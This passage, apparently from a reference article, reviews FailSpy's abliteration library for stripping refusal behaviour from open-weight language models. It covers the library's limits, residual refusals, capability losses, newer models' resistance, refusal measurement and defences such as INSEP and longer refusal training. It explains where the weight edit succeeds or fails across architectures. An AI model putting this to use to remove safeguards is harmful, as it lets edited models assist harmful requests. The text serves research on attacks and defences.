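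This made the standard edit incomplete on four of the eight larger models in Young's study, which makes it harder to claim that their safety training resists abliteration. Young also ran a version of the edit that accounts for the gains, but did not measure how much of the direction reached the stream in the running models. Llama 3 and Phi-3, the models FailSpy edited in 2024, normalize only each component's input, so the library's formula did not have this problem there.

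Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in a layer with many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The same algebra applies because the layer's output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs, and removing r̂ from each term removes it from the sum. But every expert has its own output matrix, and an unedited expert writes along r̂ whenever the router selects it, so an incomplete edit could seem to work on some prompts and fail on others. Yamaguchi and colleagues did not face this problem when they studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI mixture-of-experts model, because they ablated the residual stream at run time and left the experts' weights alone.

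## Stated limitations and what tests have found

FailSpy warned users that the library was unfinished and that the edited models might behave in untested ways. Later tests support most of these warnings, though few of the tests used FailSpy's own code or models.

### An unfinished library

FailSpy called the library barebones and its documentation "slim at the moment". The section on utility functions contains only a promise to write it. The library also had no function for saving an edited model in Hugging Face's format, which most programs for running open-weight models are designed to load. FailSpy promised to add one and meanwhile referred users to the earlier notebook. FailSpy had not fulfilled that promise by the last recorded code change, so the function was probably never added.

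Dependence on TransformerLens severely limited which models FailSpy's library could run on. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tried the library and three other tools on sixteen chat models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. FailSpy's library ran on five of them: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B. TransformerLens did not support ten of the others, and the last, Falcon Mamba, has a different architecture. Young used one version of TransformerLens, and later versions may support more models.

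Young's comparison contains nothing else specifically about FailSpy's library. Young published benchmark scores only for the other three tools, and refusal rates for only one of those three.

### Refusals that remain

The *Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card* warns about refusals and lectures and does not guarantee that the model will understand a request. FailSpy repeated these caveats almost word for word in the *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, and neither card includes any figures.

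The earliest figures for the method come from Arditi and colleagues, who tested models with edited weights on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. A classifier judged whether each reply did what the request asked. The edited Qwen 7B did so for 79.2 per cent of the requests. The edited Llama 2 7B did so for 79.9 per cent without a system prompt, but only 22.6 per cent with its default prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. The other replies were not necessarily refusals, because a muddled or irrelevant reply also fails this test.

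The Llama result suggests that an explicit instruction can still make an edited model refuse, perhaps through a mechanism that does not depend on the removed direction. This offers little protection in an open-weight model, since whoever runs the model also writes the system prompt.

Results vary greatly between models. After Young applied one of the other tools to eight models, they still refused between 2 (Zephyr 7B) and 54 (StableLM 2 12B) of every 100 harmful prompts. Zephyr's developers trained it without explicit attention to safety, so it may have refused little to begin with. The models that still refused more harmful prompts also tended to change more on harmless ones.

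### Effects on other abilities

On the model card for the third generation of edited models, *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, FailSpy claimed "no new or changed behaviour in any other respect". FailSpy also asked users there to report any quirks, so the claim describes an aim more than a result.

In Arditi's tests, removing refusal changed general benchmark scores only slightly. The edited Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 79.9 for the original. The drop on TruthfulQA was larger, from 61.8 to 59.5. Arditi's team pointed out that TruthfulQA asks about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss, so some of that drop may come from the model's loss of caution.

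For FailSpy's own work, the best available numbers are on the model card *Daredevil-8B-abliterated*. Daredevil is another developer's variant of Llama 3, which that developer edited with FailSpy's notebook. The card compares both edited models with their originals on four groups of tests:

| Model | AGIEval | GPT4All | TruthfulQA | Bigbench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 41.22 | 69.86 | 51.65 | 42.64 | 51.34 |
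| FailSpy's abliterated version 3 | 40.23 | 69.50 | 52.44 | 42.69 | 51.21 |
| Daredevil 8B | 44.13 | 73.52 | 59.05 | 46.77 | 55.87 |
| Daredevil 8B, abliterated | 43.29 | 73.33 | 57.47 | 46.17 | 55.06 |

FailSpy's model lost 0.13 points on average and Daredevil lost 0.81. The TruthfulQA score rose for one model and fell for the other. The card gives no margins of error, so the small differences mean little. None of these tests measures how often a model invents facts in free text, so the results can't confirm FailSpy's impression that version 3 hallucinated less than its predecessors.

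Mathematics scores can fall much more. Young's 2025 comparison used GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take several steps to solve. Across three tools and three models, the changes ranged from +1.51 to −18.81 percentage points. Both extremes came from Yi 1.5 9B, which scored 70.89 per cent before editing, 72.40 after one tool (a change within the margin of error) and 52.08 after another. Mistral 7B stayed within a percentage point of its original score with every tool.

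Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some internal representations. If that fully explained the damage, every edit that removed Yi's refusals should also have hurt its arithmetic. Some tools left the arithmetic intact, but Young did not report their refusal rates, and they may have changed the model too little to remove its refusals. The comparison therefore shows that an edit can do serious damage, but not how much of that damage comes from removing refusal. It also used one run per edit and each tool's default settings.

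### Whether newer models resist

Most of this evidence concerns models from 2023 and 2024. In November 2026 Young published a test of whether refusal had become harder to remove since then. It compared older and newer releases in five pairs of models, two from the Qwen family and one each from Gemma, OLMo and Mistral Small. The study used Heretic 2.0 for every edit, not FailSpy's library. WildGuard, an automatic judge, then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts that had not been used in the editing.

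After edits that remove one or more directions, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older models' (Mistral Small) to 37 points higher (OLMo). The method did worst on the newer Gemma, which refused 89 per cent of the prompts before a plain difference-in-means edit and 90 per cent after it. Gemma is one of the families whose normalization makes the standard edit incomplete, so this failure may be due more to architecture than to safety training.

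Resistance has grown less than the range suggests. Before editing, the newer Mistral Small and both newer Qwen models had refusal rates 13 to 18 points higher than their predecessors. After adjusting for this difference, the increase nearly disappears in the two Qwen pairs, and the newer Mistral Small is easier to edit than its predecessor. The Gemma increase came entirely from Young's own set of 200 prompts about malicious code, and it reversed on the public test sets. When Young repeated ten edits of the smaller models with a different random seed, the refusal rate for a single edit typically varied by about 9 points. Only the OLMo increase clearly exceeded this variation under both of the statistical models Young tried.

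Young also fixed the computing budget and capped how much an edit could change a model's behaviour on harmless prompts. Four of eight edited models other people had already published refused less than Young's best edit of the same original. For the newer large Qwen model, the published edit refused 1.4 per cent of the time and Young's refused 14.0 per cent. A high refusal rate in the study therefore does not mean that a person with more time would have failed to remove refusal.

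### What a refusal count measures

Counting telltale phrases in the first 100 tokens of each reply gave an average refusal rate within half a point of WildGuard's across 42 edited models. For individual models, the two rates differed by 7 points on average, in either direction. Counting phrases over whole replies found about 8 points more refusals than WildGuard, largely because of phrases later in the text. Young had expected phrase counting to miss refusals that WildGuard caught.

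The methods disagree partly because many replies include a disclaimer but still answer. In the 2025 comparison, Young checked 900 replies and found that phrase matching classed 72 per cent as answers, while a trained classifier classed 96 per cent as answers. Editing also reduces agreement between the methods. In the 2026 study, phrase matching and WildGuard agreed at 0.73 on the original models but at only 0.40 on the edited ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

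Young did not check WildGuard against human judgments of edited models, so its accuracy on them is uncertain. The problem is probably worse for FailSpy's library, which relies on a short list of telltale words. The library's check for damage on harmless prompts may also miss serious harm, since the 2026 study found that a small change in a model's first-token probabilities did not rule out a large loss of ability.

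### Training refusals that spread further

Abliteration depends on refusal being concentrated in one direction, so a developer could try to train models in which refusal is more spread out. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that the concentration comes from how models refuse. A typical refusal is short and begins with nearly the same words as any other, which may leave a compact and easily located trace in the activations.

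They therefore wrote longer refusals. Each one gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and then explains the ethical reasons. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and two small Qwen 2.5 models on 4,289 of these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary questions and answers to keep the models useful.

The ordinary Llama model refused all 550 harmful test questions before abliteration and 21 per cent of them afterwards. The retrained version still refused 93 per cent after abliteration. Refusal rates fell to 15 and 14 per cent in the ordinary Qwen models but stayed at 91 and 97 per cent in the retrained ones. Consistent with the explanation, abliteration of the smallest model reduced the distance between its average activations on harmful and harmless questions by 38 per cent in the ordinary version and 13 per cent in the retrained one.

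The retraining lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points and made the models 10 to 18 per cent worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. The retrained models also give longer replies when they decline. Abliteration harms a retrained model more than an ordinary one. It lowered the retrained Llama model's MMLU score by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the ordinary version. This greater loss of capability may deter some people from removing the refusals.

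The team tested the defence against only one attack, standard difference-in-means abliteration. It did not measure whether the retrained models had begun to refuse harmless requests, an obvious risk when nearly half the training examples are refusals.

### Making harm harder to locate

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead targets the estimate of the refusal direction. The method fine-tunes the model until harmful and harmless activations overlap along that direction, while still requiring it to refuse the harmful prompts.

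To measure the overlap, the researchers take each activation's position along r̂ and compute

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless prompts and v₁ and v₂ are their variances, which measure how widely each group spreads. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the averages were 6.4 and 1.4. If each group has a variance of 1, then d = 25/2 = 12.5 and the groups barely touch. If each has a variance of 25, d falls to 0.5 and they overlap heavily. Shrinking all the activations would not help the model, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink together.

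At each training step, the software picks the harmful and harmless prompts that are currently easiest to tell apart, recomputes the direction and adjusts a small set of added weights to lower d. Further terms penalise the model for departing from its original refusals or its original answers to harmless questions. Without these penalties, the model could reach a low d by no longer distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and it would then stop refusing. The penalties force the model to base refusal on features that removing r̂ does not affect.

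Brugere's team tested INSEP on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters against five attacks: standard abliteration, two variants of it, Heretic, and prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of a compliant reply. A classifier scored the replies from 0 to 1 for compliance with harmful requests. For Qwen 2.5 7B, INSEP lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.05 under standard abliteration and from 0.85 to 0.17 under Heretic. The model's MMLU score barely changed, and its refusals of harmless prompts rose from about 5 per cent to 6 per cent. Results were weaker on Mistral 7B.

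The team also checked whether replies were coherent and answered the question, since a broken model can look safe. Another defence in the study lowered a small Llama model's harm score to 0.003, but that model refused 86 per cent of harmless prompts. Abu Shairah's team checked coherence but did not test harmless prompts, so their results cannot rule out excessive refusal.

The main attacks used prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, though the researchers report that INSEP also withstood attacks using a separate collection of prompts. They did not test an attacker who adapts the search for a direction to the defended model. INSEP also does not help against harmful fine-tuning. On Llama 3.2 1B, a short run of harmful fine-tuning produced a harm score of 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it.

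The training that defences require is another obstacle. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes adding a false signal for the attacker to remove, notes that earlier defences need a separate training run for every version of a model, and sometimes extra data and tuning. A developer can include this in its own training, but nobody can add it to copies that people have already downloaded.

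### The argument over risk

Arditi and colleagues estimated that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5. The INSEP result supports the premise of their argument that fine-tuning already posed the same risk, because it shows that a model can resist abliteration well while remaining as exposed to fine-tuning as before.

A researcher who supervised the work later revised part of the argument in a comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. The supervisor had assumed that anyone who cared would fine-tune, and that one such person was enough because others could download the result. "I was wrong on that one", the supervisor wrote, because there was real demand for an easier and cheaper method, helped by good libraries and tutorials. The supervisor still thought that models without refusals would have been available anyway, and that the method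 had not made much difference to their availability.

Both points can be true, since ease matters most for models that no one has yet altered and much less once an edited copy is online.

Arditi's argument compares two ways of removing refusal from the same model, and its conclusion does not depend on how dangerous that model is. Removing refusal adds little ability. In one experiment that Young cites, removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 per cent but improved the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The harm an edited model can do therefore depends mainly on the original model's abilities, which have been increasing.

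The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones and stresses that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the model scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models overall came within five points of estimated expert performance.

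Other open-weight models did about as well on that test, so defenders of open release can argue that one more such model adds little to what people can already download. This argument works for any single release, but many small additions can add up to a large change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it remains unclear how much extra risk open weights create compared with closed models.

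A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, monitor use and correct faults for everyone at once. With open weights, a correction reaches only those who choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that developers therefore need to set their margin of safety differently. If anyone can remove refusal for a few dollars, testing a model with its refusals intact is a poor measure of the risk of releasing it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measured dangerous abilities after removing the safeguards, and found no sign in public documents that developers of open-weight models were doing this comprehensively. Meta, whose Llama 3 was the basis for most of FailSpy's edited models, generally published no quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities.
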